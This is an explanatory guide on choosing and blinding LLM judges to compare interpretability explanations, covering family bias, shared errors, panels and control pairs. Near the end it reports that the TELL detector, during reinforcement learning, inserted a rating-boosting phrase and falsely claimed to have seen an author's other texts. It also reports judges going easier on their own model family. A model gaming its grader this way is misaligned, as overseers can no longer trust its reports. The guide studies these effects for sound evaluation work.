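A judge shows self-preference when it favours text that it wrote itself, and family preference when it favours text by its sibling models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, describe such favouritism with a simple model. The probability that a judge prefers text A to text B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\delta + b_A - b_B),$$

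where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\delta$ is the difference in quality. The terms $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the extra support that the judge gives each text for reasons other than quality. If Qwen wrote A and Llama wrote B, a Qwen judge that favours its family has a larger $b_A$, and A wins more than half the time even when the two are equally good. If Qwen wrote both, $b_A$ and $b_B$ are about the same and drop out.

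The invented team's old and new methods both use a Qwen explainer, so a Qwen judge's bias toward Qwen's prose should largely cancel out in the comparison. Some bias may remain if the new prompt allows Qwen's usual style while the old one requires clipped phrases, because the new explanations would then be closer to the prose the judge favors.

Shared guesses are another problem. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* points out that a model grading an answer in effect has to answer the question itself and compare. Two copies of a model tend to give the same answer, so the grader tends to approve whether or not the answer is right. In the team's case, a Qwen judge that reads the passages for the debt feature may make the same first guess as the Qwen explainer, "references to money", and prefer the old explanation because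 it matches. A judge from the explainer's family could therefore even put a new method at a disadvantage for getting past the obvious guess.

A judge from the scorer's model family can bias the comparison toward the new method, because the team tuned only that method against the scorer. If the tuning found wording that Qwen models handle well, only the new explanations contain it. A Qwen judge may respond to the same wording and repeat the scorer's mistake.

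A judge's agreement with the scorer is weaker evidence when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each picks the better of two explanations 80% of the time, and both explanations are equally likely to be the better one beforehand. When the scorer picks the new explanation, the odds that it is better are 4 to 1. If the judge agrees and its mistakes are independent of the scorer's, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the scorer, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

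If the same explainer wrote both sets of explanations, it matters more that the judge is independent of the scorer than of the explainer. If the two methods use different explainers, the judge should be unrelated to the scorer and to both explainers.

Whether the judge is related to the target model usually matters least. The judge reads text and does not see the target's activations, so there is no obvious reason the relationship would bias it toward one explanation. With natural language autoencoders, however, the explainer and the scorer both start as copies of the target model, so a judge related to the target is also related to both of them.

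### How much judges favour their own family

*Who Judges Matters* measures family preference in four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts of the kind people send to chatbots. One judge from each family then compared the answers from every pair of families on every prompt, once in each order. That came to 2,328 verdicts per judge and 9,312 in total.

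No model judged its own answers, so any favouritism is towards other models in its family. The researchers averaged the verdicts from the two answer orders, so a pair counts as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. A judge's support for a family is the average share of its comparisons that the family wins.

The obvious way to look for bias is to take one judge and compare its support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620. A judge's four support figures always add up to 2, so the other families got an average of $(2 - 0.620)/3 = 0.460$, and Qwen's advantage is 0.160. But Qwen may simply have written better answers. The judges from the other three families also liked them, giving Qwen an average of 0.544. A fairer comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge:

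$$0.620 - 0.544 = 0.076 .$$

For Yi, the obvious comparison errs in the opposite direction and hides the judge's lift, its extra support for its own family. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the other judges gave them only 0.421, so the lift is also 0.076. The Yi judge looks even-handed next to the average of 0.501 it gave the other families because Yi's answers were weak.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Lift (95% interval) | Comparison within one judge |
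|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) | 0.056 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) | −0.004 |

The algebra shows why the last column misleads. Write the support of judge $j$ for family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is how good the family's answers are in the eyes of all the judges and $\gamma_{jc}$ is what this particular judge adds or takes away. Both terms sum to zero across the four families, and $\gamma_{jc}$ also sums to zero across the four judges. Comparing families within judge $f$ gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which mixes quality with favouritism. Comparing judges on family $f$ gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and quality has gone. In these data, the comparison within one judge tracked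 the families' overall ability almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95.

The average lift across the four families is 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). The bias in a single comparison is probably somewhat smaller, because the other judges were not neutral either. Each of them compared Qwen with its own family in one of Qwen's three pairs. If every judge favours its own family by the same amount $\beta$, a family's own judge raises its support by $\beta$, while the others lower it by $\beta/3$. The lift is then $\tfrac{4}{3}\beta$, so $\beta$ is about 5 points. On that assumption, if two answers were equally good, a judge from the same family as one of the writers would favour that writer's answer by about 55 to 45.

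The researchers also checked whether the judges had noticed real differences in quality that the comparison did not capture. Two people with training in language processing judged 400 pairs without knowing who wrote the answers, and agreed on 266. For the pairs that could be matched to the judges' verdicts, adding the human verdict to a regression hardly changed the same-family coefficient (0.370 before, 0.382 after). The human labels are noisy, so small differences in quality may remain unaccounted for.

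The size of the lift depends on the analysis settings, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 combinations. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift fell to 3.7 points. All four families date from 2024, and the texts were chat answers, so the 6.7 points should not be used as a correction for explanations written by current models.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate quality from favouritism in a different way. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three trained people rate each answer on six qualities such as completeness and faithfulness, and asked the same nine models to rate them too. They then fitted

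$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own text}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{sibling's text}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon .$$

$\tilde{S}$ is the judge's rating and $S$ is the human one. $\delta_j$ and $\beta_j$ allow for a judge that is generally stricter than people or less sensitive to quality. $\eta_d$ adjusts for the quality being assessed, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ measures self-preference and $\lambda_F$ measures family preference.

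GPT and Claude judges rated other models from their own families higher than the human scores warranted, and Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about 0.02, roughly as large as the self-preference. The result held when ratings from other model families replaced the human scores.

The Llama findings are reasonably consistent, since Llama also had the smallest lift in *Who Judges Matters*. This suggests that family preference varies by model family, so a team cannot assume the average applies to its own judge.

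Most judges in *Play Favorites* showed more self-preference on open questions than on summaries. Comparing an explanation with the passages behind it is more like checking a summary, so judges may show less self-preference there. But the summaries came from older datasets that the models may have seen in training, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues could not rule this out as the reason for the difference.

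### Familiar text and the size of the judge

A judge might favour answers from its own model family because their text is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from others. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 50% and 25% per token.

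The researchers then added this likelihood to a regression that already controlled for quality, length and style. The same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. The odds advantage of being from the judge's family therefore shrank from a factor of about 1.35 to 1.12, which was still statistically significant (p = 0.006).

The regression does not show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a variable is added, even if that variable is not a cause. Good writing may also be both easier to predict and more deserving of a high rating. Testing whether familiarity is a cause would require making text more or less predictable without changing its quality.

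Chen, Wang and colleagues came closer to such a test by rewriting answers. They compared each judge's win rate for its own answers with the win rate a panel of three outside models gave those answers, and treated the excess as self-preference. For the untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the excess was 18.7 points. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both sides' answers in the same "attractive" style, the excess fell to 7.2 points. Style therefore seems to account for part of the self-preference, though rewriting can also remove real differences between answers.

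These results suggest that a short feature label such as "references to money" gives a judge little to recognise. Explanations from natural language autoencoders are much longer and can show more of a model family's habits, so the choice of judge probably matters more for them.

Larger models showed much less self-preference. Qwen2.5 favoured its own answers by 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and by 2.1 at 14 billion. For untuned Llama 3.1 models, the figures were 21.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.4 at 70 billion. Models trained to reason at length were not reliably better, and one with 32 billion parameters favoured its own answers by 4.8 points. Small judges cost less to run, but a weak judge from another family may give worse verdicts than a strong one from the explainer's own family. Changing families could therefore be a mistake if it means using a much smaller model.

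### Evidence that family preference changes little

Some evaluations reached the same conclusions with or without judges related to the models they scored. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) rank models on custom tasks with a panel of judges from several vendors. They recalculated the rankings after dropping every judge that shared a vendor with the model it was scoring. No ranking changed, and no score moved by more than 0.016.

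This is limited evidence because the rankings contained only three models, and in one ranking the scores were 0.963, 0.921 and 0.843, so a shift of 0.016 could not have changed the order. Apartsin and Aperstein also estimated directly how much GPT-4o-mini favoured itself on three tasks and got +0.04, −0.04 and −0.04, which shows no consistent pattern. Family preference was therefore harmless in their study, partly because the gaps between the models were wide.

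*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used three newer judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to decide whether chatbots' responses to prompts about risks to children were acceptable. A regression on 7,489 verdicts, which controlled for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed, found that the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when the judge and the model came from the same family (coefficient −0.350, p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). Plots of failure rates by judge showed no strong sign of this leniency.

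The order of the models stayed much the same because the differences between them were larger than the same-family effect. GPT-5.4's coefficient relative to Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, was 1.834. In every same-family pair in this regression, the model was judging its own responses, so the result reflects self-preference and may overstate how much a judge would favor a different model from its own family.

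The leniency matters for explanations that describe questionable behaviour by the target model, such as hiding a suspicion that it is being tested. A judge that excuses its own model's responses might also prefer the explanation that makes the target look better. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to choose a judge from outside the target's family for these explanations.

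These findings are compatible. A bias of a few percentage points does not matter if the judge picks the new explanations in 75% of pairs, but it can account for the whole result if the judge picks them in 54%. A team rarely knows in advance which result it will get, so it makes sense to choose an unrelated judge, which usually costs no more.

### Errors that different families share

Developers train their models on much of the same web text and often aim for high scores on the same benchmarks, so models from different families may make the same mistakes. For example, if models in every family have learned to favor precise-sounding text, judges from three families could all prefer an explanation that lists "overdue bills and court-ordered payments" when the feature responds to money in general.

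*CoEval* includes an unintended measurement of how much judges from different vendors agree. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 573 answers to science questions as right or wrong, and their verdicts were identical on every item. Those verdicts had a correlation of 0.859 with the answer key, so all three judges departed from the key on the same items.

Apartsin and Aperstein think the judges agreed because each independently reached the truth, and that surely explains most of the agreement. Some of the departures from the answer key may also be faults in the key, which relied on exact matching and could have rejected a correct answer worded differently. But all three families shared any real mistakes, so the second and third judges added no information on these questions.

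Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, gave nine models pairs of texts for which people had already chosen the better one, and added a remark that the user preferred the other. Random guessing would be right half the time. Eight of the nine models, which came from six families, scored between 24% and 46%, and only GPT-4o did better, at 58.5%. Using a judge from another family therefore doesn't protect against this bias if the prompt hints at the answer the team hopes for.

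The same researchers measured how similarly models behave by comparing their responses to five prompts. The distances between Qwen and GPT models were 0.045 to 0.065, about the same as distances within a family, while Kimi-K2.5 was 0.103 to 0.145 from every other model. The measurement is rough because it used so few prompts, but it shows that a different developer does not guarantee different behaviour.

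Training on another model's outputs also makes model families less distinct. It can lead to preference leakage, in which a judge inflates the scores of models trained on data from the judge or a related model. Apartsin and Aperstein cite this finding as a reason to keep vendors separate. Leakage is easy to miss because a model's name doesn't indicate whose outputs it was trained on. If a team used Claude's summaries for the first stage of training a natural language autoencoder for Qwen, the explainer would learn to write like Claude, and Claude would no longer be an outside judge.

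A model's name can also make its origins easy to miss. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the models that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested, carries DeepSeek's name but was built on Qwen2.5-32B. Because some of its training data came from DeepSeek, it belongs to both families and would not count as unrelated to an explainer from either one.

Shared errors are particularly dangerous in a panel, because agreement looks like confirmation. Apartsin and Aperstein weighted each judge by how well it agreed with the rest. When they added six judges that scored at random to four competent ones, the random judges got almost no influence. When they added five bad judges that all made the same error, the five became the consensus and the ranking was reversed. That was a constructed worst case, but it shows that a team can't tell from agreement alone whether its judges are right. The team can use the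 verdicts to measure how much the errors overlap only if some pairs have known answers.

### Judges from another family can also be worse

Wang and colleagues tested whether a second model corrects a biased judge better when it comes from a different family. Qwen2.5-72B answered multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained a misleading cue. The cue might say that most people had chosen a certain option (bandwagon), that experts recommended it (authority), or that the user believed it (sycophancy), or it might be an irrelevant remark (distraction). A second model then read the question, Qwen's reasoning and Qwen's answer, and gave the final answer. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct, with 200 questions for each type of cue.

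| Second model | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-72B alone) | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

GPT-4o helped with bandwagon and authority cues. On the bandwagon cue, the other four outside models did worse than having no second model. A same-family pair, with Qwen2.5-72B checking Qwen2.5-7B, scored 83.5, 74.0, 92.7 and 72.5. GPT-4o beat this pair on every cue except sycophancy, but the two setups started with different models, and Wang and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

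Kimi-K2.5 behaved least like the other models. It answered 87.5% of the bandwagon questions correctly when it worked alone, but 40% after reading Qwen's reasoning. Neither how differently it behaved from Qwen nor its own resistance to the cue predicted how well it would check Qwen's work.

These second models were not blind judges, because they saw another model's reasoning and conclusion. For a blind comparison, the result mainly supports keeping the automatic score and the scorer's output out of the judge's prompt. It also means a team has to test a candidate judge on the actual task, because good results elsewhere may not carry over.

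### Could a relative of the target model judge better?

There is a reasonable argument for choosing a judge from the target model's own family. A model may have access to its own workings that outsiders lack, or it may at least use words and concepts the way other models in its family do. A Qwen feature that looks arbitrary to Claude might make sense to another Qwen model that learned from the same data. On this view, an outside judge would reject true explanations because it doesn't understand the model they describe.

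The first part of the argument doesn't apply to an ordinary judge. When a Qwen or Claude judge compares two explanations, it reads their text and doesn't see the target's activations. Even a copy of the target model needs training before it can put an activation into words. If a model does have useful access to its own states, it is better used as the explainer, and an outside judge can then assess what it wrote.

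The second part is stronger. A judge from the same family might recognise that a strange-looking set of passages belongs together because its own training grouped them the same way. But this advantage is hard to separate from the shared guesses that make such a judge unreliable. If a Qwen judge prefers an explanation that every judge from another family rejects, it may have recognised something real about Qwen, or it may share the Qwen explainer's mistake.

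Most interpretability researchers also want descriptions that people can use, and an explanation that only another Qwen model can follow does not meet that goal. Judges from a different family do not seem to be at a great disadvantage. For instance, Lek and colleagues' DeepSeek judge was unrelated to the target models but could still nearly always pick the right continuation from the explanations of Anthropic's autoencoders.

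A sensible compromise is to use a judge from a different model family for the main result and, if there is money left, add a judge from the target's own family. A person can read a sample of the pairs on which the two disagree. The same-family judge's verdict should not replace the other's, and neither verdict shows whether an explanation is true of the target's computation, because that takes an experiment on the target model.

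### Choosing one judge or a panel

A team can make the choice in the following order.

1. **Trace the lineage of every model involved.** For the target, the explainers and the scorer, list the developer, the parent model and any model whose outputs went into the training data. Include models that the team consulted while tuning. If someone used Claude to pick the best of twenty prompts, Claude helped to select the new explanations and is not an independent judge of them.

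2. **Rule out the scorer's relatives.** This comes first because the team tuned only one of the two methods against the scorer, so a shared quirk will favour that method.

3. **Compare the explainers.** If both methods use the same explainer, a judge related to it is a tolerable second choice. If they use different explainers, rule out the relatives of both. A judge related to only one of them could give it about 55% of the comparisons when the explanations are equally good.

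4. **Rule out the target's relatives if a good alternative exists.** This is more important when the explanations describe the target's conduct. With natural language autoencoders, step 2 has already ruled them out, because the scorer is itself a relative of the target.

5. **Take the most capable model that is left.** Then test it on pairs for which the better explanation is already known. If it can't tell a correct explanation from one that belongs to another feature, its independence is worth nothing.

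6. **Check how familiar the text is to the judge.** With an open model, the team can compute the average log-probability of the old and new explanations. A large gap is a warning that familiarity may affect the verdict, though it doesn't prove it.

Sometimes no unrelated judge is available. Suppose the old method uses Llama, the new one uses Qwen, and the team can run only those two families. It can average the verdicts of one judge from each family so that their biases offset each other, though one bias may be stronger. With the lifts from *Who Judges Matters*, and the same allowance for judges that aren't neutral, the Qwen judge would favour Qwen by about 5.7 points and the Llama judge would favour Llama by about 2.6. The average would still favour Qwen by about 1.6 points, which is much less than with the Qwen judge alone but still matters if the methods are close.

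One well-tested judge is enough for routine checks during development. A panel is worth the money when the result will be published or when the first judge finds only a small difference. Three judges from three families are a practical number, provided each would have passed the steps above alone. In *Who Judges Matters*, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons, so adding a judge from a candidate's family just to reach three can do harm.

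Weak judges can also make a panel less reliable. In *CoEval*, the two judges that agreed best had a reliability of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding a third judge lowered it to 0.45, and a fourth lowered it to 0.40. The panel included two very small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. Judges whose ratings don't match any other judge's add mostly noise, though high agreement doesn't prove accuracy, as the shared errors show.

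A diverse panel helps when its members have opposite biases. One of the judges in *CoEval* gave lower scores to longer answers (a correlation of −0.177) and another gave them higher scores (+0.234). In the panel's average, the correlation was only 0.010. If all the judges had favored long answers, averaging would have left the bias in place. It is therefore worth checking each judge's verdicts against simple properties such as length before combining them. Reporting each judge's result alongside the panel's also lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on one judge.

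The team should choose the judges and decide how to combine their verdicts before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it could try several judges and report only the one whose verdicts favor the new method, which would bring back the selection problem that the blind judge was supposed to solve.

The invented team has used Qwen for everything, so it rules out all Qwen models, models built on Qwen's weights and models trained on Qwen's outputs. It chooses a large Claude model after confirming that nobody used Claude for tuning and that the Qwen explainer had no extra training on Claude's text. It also names a Gemini model and a Mistral model to join Claude on a panel if Claude's preference is slight.

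## Setting up the blind comparison

The hypothetical team has 200 features, two explanations of each and a Claude judge. The judge's verdicts will depend on which features the team picks, which passages it shows and how it words the question. The team should make these choices before it can see which choices favour the new method.

### Writing the plan before seeing any verdicts

The first step is to state a claim specific enough to test. One example is that, for a feature drawn at random, the new explanation matches the feature's activity better than the old one does. "The new method is better" is too vague.

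The team should then use a fixed rule to choose one new explanation per feature to compare with the original, because the best of several revisions can beat the original by luck. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a one-shot explanation, revises it up to four times and ranks all the versions on seven metrics. A revised version came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if five explanations are equally good and their scores vary independently, one of the four revisions will come first 80% of the time by luck. That figure falls towards 50% if the revisions are nearly identical. The same metrics also guided the revisions, so these win rates are weak evidence that revising helps.

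The features should be a random sample. Testing only those whose automatic score rose can make a new method appear to win when it is no better. Suppose the new explanation is better for 100 features and worse for another 100, and the scorer rates the better explanation higher 80% of the time. The score then rises for 80 features in the first group and 20 in the second. Even a judge that always picked the better explanation would prefer the new one for 80 of those 100 features, although the two methods are equally good overall.

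A small random sample may contain few of the features that matter most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore tested both 100 random active features and the 100 whose removal does the most damage to the target model, for each autoencoder. Comparing autoencoders, each with its own features, also requires similar samples. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* matched its samples on how often the features were active, so that one design did not get a larger share of rare features.

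The plan should also fix the judge's exact version and settings, the prompt, the main question, the analysis and the result that would count as confirmation. The team can try out prompts on a few features that it leaves out of the final 200. If it changes the plan after seeing verdicts, it should report the results under both the original and revised plans.

### Choosing the evidence

A judge that sees only the two explanations would probably choose "money that someone owes" over "references to money" because it sounds more informative, even if the feature responds to every price tag.

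Showing only the passages that activate the feature most strongly is better, but still misleading. The top passages for the debt feature might all be about overdue bills, which would make the new explanation look perfect. If the feature is also weakly active on salaries and ticket prices, the old explanation is closer to the truth, but the judge can't see that from the top passages. Active passages of any strength also can't rule out an explanation that is too broad, because "text in English" would fit every one of them. As *DECODE* (2026) points out, active passages help people see what pattern a feature captures but don't test whether an explanation is specific to it.

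The judge therefore needs three kinds of passage:

- **Strongly active passages** show the feature's clearest use.
- **Weakly active passages** show how far the feature extends, and can expose an explanation that is too narrow.
- **Near misses** are inactive passages that resemble the active ones, and can expose an explanation that is too broad.

Random inactive passages are easy to collect but rarely help, because a recipe or a football report fits neither explanation.

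A team could adapt the procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which split its articles into two sets of about 500,000 tokens, one for writing explanations and one for testing them. The explainer saw up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's activation range. The test used up to 50 active examples spread across the same four quarters, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 harder inactive ones on which a feature with a similar direction was active.

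That last rule finds near misses without using either explanation. If the team searched for inactive passages containing the word "money", it would find near misses that count against only the old explanation, and a search for unpaid bills would do the same for the new one. A larger share of near misses favours narrow explanations, and a larger share of weakly active passages favours broad ones. The invented team uses four passages of each kind.

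All twelve passages should be new to both the explainer and the scorer, since reused evidence can mislead even a blind judge. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Llama 3 70B checked an automatic feature classifier without seeing its labels, but it read the same short list of tokens the classifier had used. The two agreed reliably. This supports the way the classifier reads the list, but a misleading list would have misled both.

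For natural language autoencoders, the evidence is the source text up to the token where the activation was taken. This text can't show whether claims about the target model's plans are true, so the team should exclude those claims or count them separately.

### Hiding the method

Labeling the explanations A and B isn't enough to blind the judge, because file names, feature numbers, scores and row order can all reveal which method produced each one. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), two people rated a model's responses after researchers had altered its activations to different degrees. Each person saw the rows in a different random order, with the model, experimental condition and automatic score hidden. The researcher who settled their disagreements was blind to the same information, a precaution that is easy to forget.

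The wording and formatting of an explanation can also reveal which method produced it. If every new explanation begins with "This feature activates on" or uses bullet points, the judge can recognise that they came from the same method, even if the method isn't named. A script can remove stock openings, bullets and bold type from both sets without changing what they claim.

Length and tone are harder to deal with. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared human preferences with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of chatbot responses. All three models tended to favour text about concrete structures and measurable processes over text that embraced uncertainty, while people tended to favour the reverse. On questions about academic life, GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal answers than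 the Reddit users whose votes supplied the human preferences. The study did not test explanations of features, but a judge with similar preferences could choose the invented team's new explanation for its length and concreteness alone, since it has twelve words and three concrete examples, while the old one has only three words.

One remedy is to have a model rewrite both explanations in the same style and at the same length. This keeps all 200 pairs, and the earlier experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues suggests that rewriting can remove much of a judge's self-preference. But rewriting can also change the content. Cutting the new explanation to three words might give "debts and bills", which omits the court-ordered payments. Expanding the old one to twelve words might give "references to money, such as prices, wages and the cost of goods", which adds claims that weren't in the old explanation.

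The other remedy is to keep only pairs of similar length. This preserves every word as the method produced it, but it may leave very few pairs, perhaps 15 of the team's 200. The features in those pairs would also be unusual, probably ones for which the new method added little, so the result would apply to them and not to the random sample in the plan. Filtering by length also doesn't remove differences in tone.

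A third option is to rerun both explainers with the same word limit, so that each method determines what its explanations leave out. However, the team would then be testing modified versions of both methods and would have to recompute the automatic scores.

Every option has a drawback, because length is partly style and partly content, and an explanation that correctly says more should be allowed to win. The most defensible plan is to use the script-cleaned originals for the main comparison, then repeat it with both explanations rewritten. If the new method wins only with the originals, its advantage may be length or tone, but the rewriting may also have removed real content. The rewriting model should be unrelated to the explainers and the judge, and it shouldn't be told which explanation is new. A person should check a sample of the rewrites against the originals for added, missing or reversed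 claims.

### Asking one question at a time

A judge asked "Which explanation is better?" has to decide what "better" means, and it could mean at least three things. Accuracy is how well an explanation matches where the feature is active and where it is not. Specificity is how much the explanation narrows things down, rightly or wrongly. Clarity is how easily a reader can understand it. The new explanation of the debt feature is more specific, but it is more accurate only if the feature tracks debts. A judge asked only which explanation is better could choose the new one for its specificity without determining whether it is more accurate. Lek and colleagues avoided this problem by giving separate judges separate questions and separate evidence.

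The answers can differ a lot between questions. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares explanations from a new method with those from a baseline, IG, on 50 patient episodes. An LLM judge compared each pair on three questions, and four experienced clinicians then did the same. The clinicians answered the first two questions blind and locked those answers before seeing the analyses behind the explanations, which they needed for the third question, on faithfulness. Each cell shows how many pairs the new method won, how many the baseline won and how many were tied.

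| Question | Clinicians' majority | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-level reasoning | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Actionability | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| Faithfulness | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

The new method won clearly on reasoning and by a smaller margin on actionability. The clinicians saw almost no difference on faithfulness. The researchers say the clinicians and the LLM judge agreed in direction on all three questions, but the clinicians' 4 to 4 result on faithfulness favors neither method. A single overall question would probably have shown a win for the new method and hidden the lack of difference on faithfulness.

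The hypothetical team's main question to the judge is about accuracy, because the team's claim is about accuracy. The team asks about specificity and clarity in separate calls so that one answer cannot influence the next.

The comparison also needs a rule on ties. Without ties, the judge must state a preference for every pair, which can reveal slight but real differences. But when two texts are equally good, it has to choose on some other basis, such as position or length. *Compare without Despair* (2024) found that automatic raters with no tie option usually gave inconsistent verdicts when two models' outputs were hard to tell apart. With a tie option, the judge can report that the evidence doesn't separate the explanations, but it may also use ties to avoid difficult cases. It also may not use ties as people would. In the clinical study, the LLM judge never called a tie on actionability,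 while the clinicians' majority did so 18 times. Ties are still worth allowing here because many pairs of feature labels will mean nearly the same thing, and the prompt should say when a tie is appropriate.

The team could instead have the judge score each explanation alone, then compare the scores. *CBX-Bench* (2026) includes this design for explanations of image classifiers, with scales of 1 to 5, 1 to 7 and 1 to 9. Separate scoring removes any effect of presentation order and can reveal that both explanations are poor. But direct comparison suits the team's claim better, because a judge that sees both explanations can check passages that fit only one of them. If scored separately, "references to money" and "money that someone owes" might each get a 4.

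### The prompt and the order swap

For the debt feature, the prompt could read as follows, shortened here from twelve passages to six:

> A feature inside a language model is active on some passages and inactive on others.
>
> Strongly active: "The court ordered him to repay $4,000 within thirty days." "Your electricity bill is now two months overdue."
>
> Weakly active: "She still owed her brother for the bus fare." "They took out a loan to fix the roof."
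>
> Inactive: "Tickets cost $12 at the door." "He found a ten-pound note in his coat."
>
> Description A: references to money
>
> Description B: money that someone owes, such as loans, overdue bills and court-ordered payments
>
> Which description better matches where the feature is active and inactive? Check both against every passage. Extra detail counts in a description's favour only if the passages support it. Answer A or B, or "tie" if they fit the passages equally well.

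The prompt doesn't mention a new method, an automatic score or what the team hopes to find. In this invented example, the judge should choose B, because A also fits the two inactive passages. Real passages are longer and messier, so the team should mark the tokens on which the feature is active.

The team could also ask the judge for a short reason before its verdict. Reasons help people spot a judge that has misread the passages, though a plausible reason doesn't prove that the judge used it to reach the verdict.

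The team then runs each prompt twice in separate calls, with the two descriptions swapped. This shows which verdicts depend on position, whereas randomising the order once per pair would only balance the positions on average. The swap doubles the number of calls for the main question to 400.

### Control pairs

The team should include some pairs whose answer it already knows. It mixes these in with the real pairs, in the same format and in both orders, so that the judge can't treat them differently.

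**Identical pairs** show the same explanation twice. The right answer is a tie, and a judge that keeps choosing A is responding to position.

A **half-shuffled pair** contains a feature's own explanation and one that the same method wrote for a different feature. Any competent judge should choose the feature's own explanation. A judge that often chooses the other one is not using the passages.

In **fully shuffled pairs**, the judge sees the old and new explanations of one feature with another feature's passages, so neither explanation is about the right feature. An explanation may occasionally fit by accident, but if the judge still prefers the new method's explanations, it is probably rewarding their style. This control is the most relevant to the team's worry about length and examples.

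*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses a similar idea to study models deliberately trained to have a quirk. A judge reads 100 words extracted from a model's activations and counts how many relate to the quirk. The researchers also applied each judge to models with different quirks, where a high count could only reflect chance, shared vocabulary or the judge's errors. They used these counts as a noise floor for the real ones.

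**Pairs with a known better answer** test finer distinctions. The team can take an explanation that people have checked and make one detail wrong, for instance by changing "money that someone owes" to "money that someone has saved". The two versions are nearly identical in length and style, so the judge has to use the evidence to choose between them. Pairs in which the longer explanation is wrong also help show whether the judge favors accuracy or detail.

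With 20 pairs of each kind, the controls add 160 calls to the 400. Before running the controls, the team should set the score the judge must reach on them to be trusted.

### TELL: explanations of AI-written text

*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) reports one of the more elaborate blind comparisons of explanations. TELL is a detector of AI-written text that marks suspicious phrases and explains why each suggests a human or an AI author. It explains documents rather than activations, but the comparison raises the same problems of style and judgement.

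The researchers built TELL from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, with Grok-4.1-Fast rating how credible its explanations were. During training, TELL learned to add the phrase "this is a very common strong AI sign", which raised the rating without adding information. It also claimed to have seen an author's punctuation in other texts. The researchers changed the rating prompt to stop this.

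For the evaluation they used 200 documents, each with comments from five human experts on whether a person or an AI had written it. The procedure was:

1. TELL produced one explanation per document.
2. A model rewrote the human comments to resemble TELL's style, with instructions to keep every claim. The researchers used the same model for this as for TELL.
3. Five judges received the document and the six texts in random order, without their sources or the document's true author.
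4. Each judge ranked the six by how convincing they were, considering concrete evidence, falsifiability, coherence, plausibility and fit with the real world.
5. The researchers calculated how often TELL ranked above a human comment on each document, and averaged over documents and judges.

| Judge | TELL's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.1% |
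| Gemma 4 26B | 67.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 66.3% |
| Average | 72.3% (95% interval 68.3 to 76.2) |

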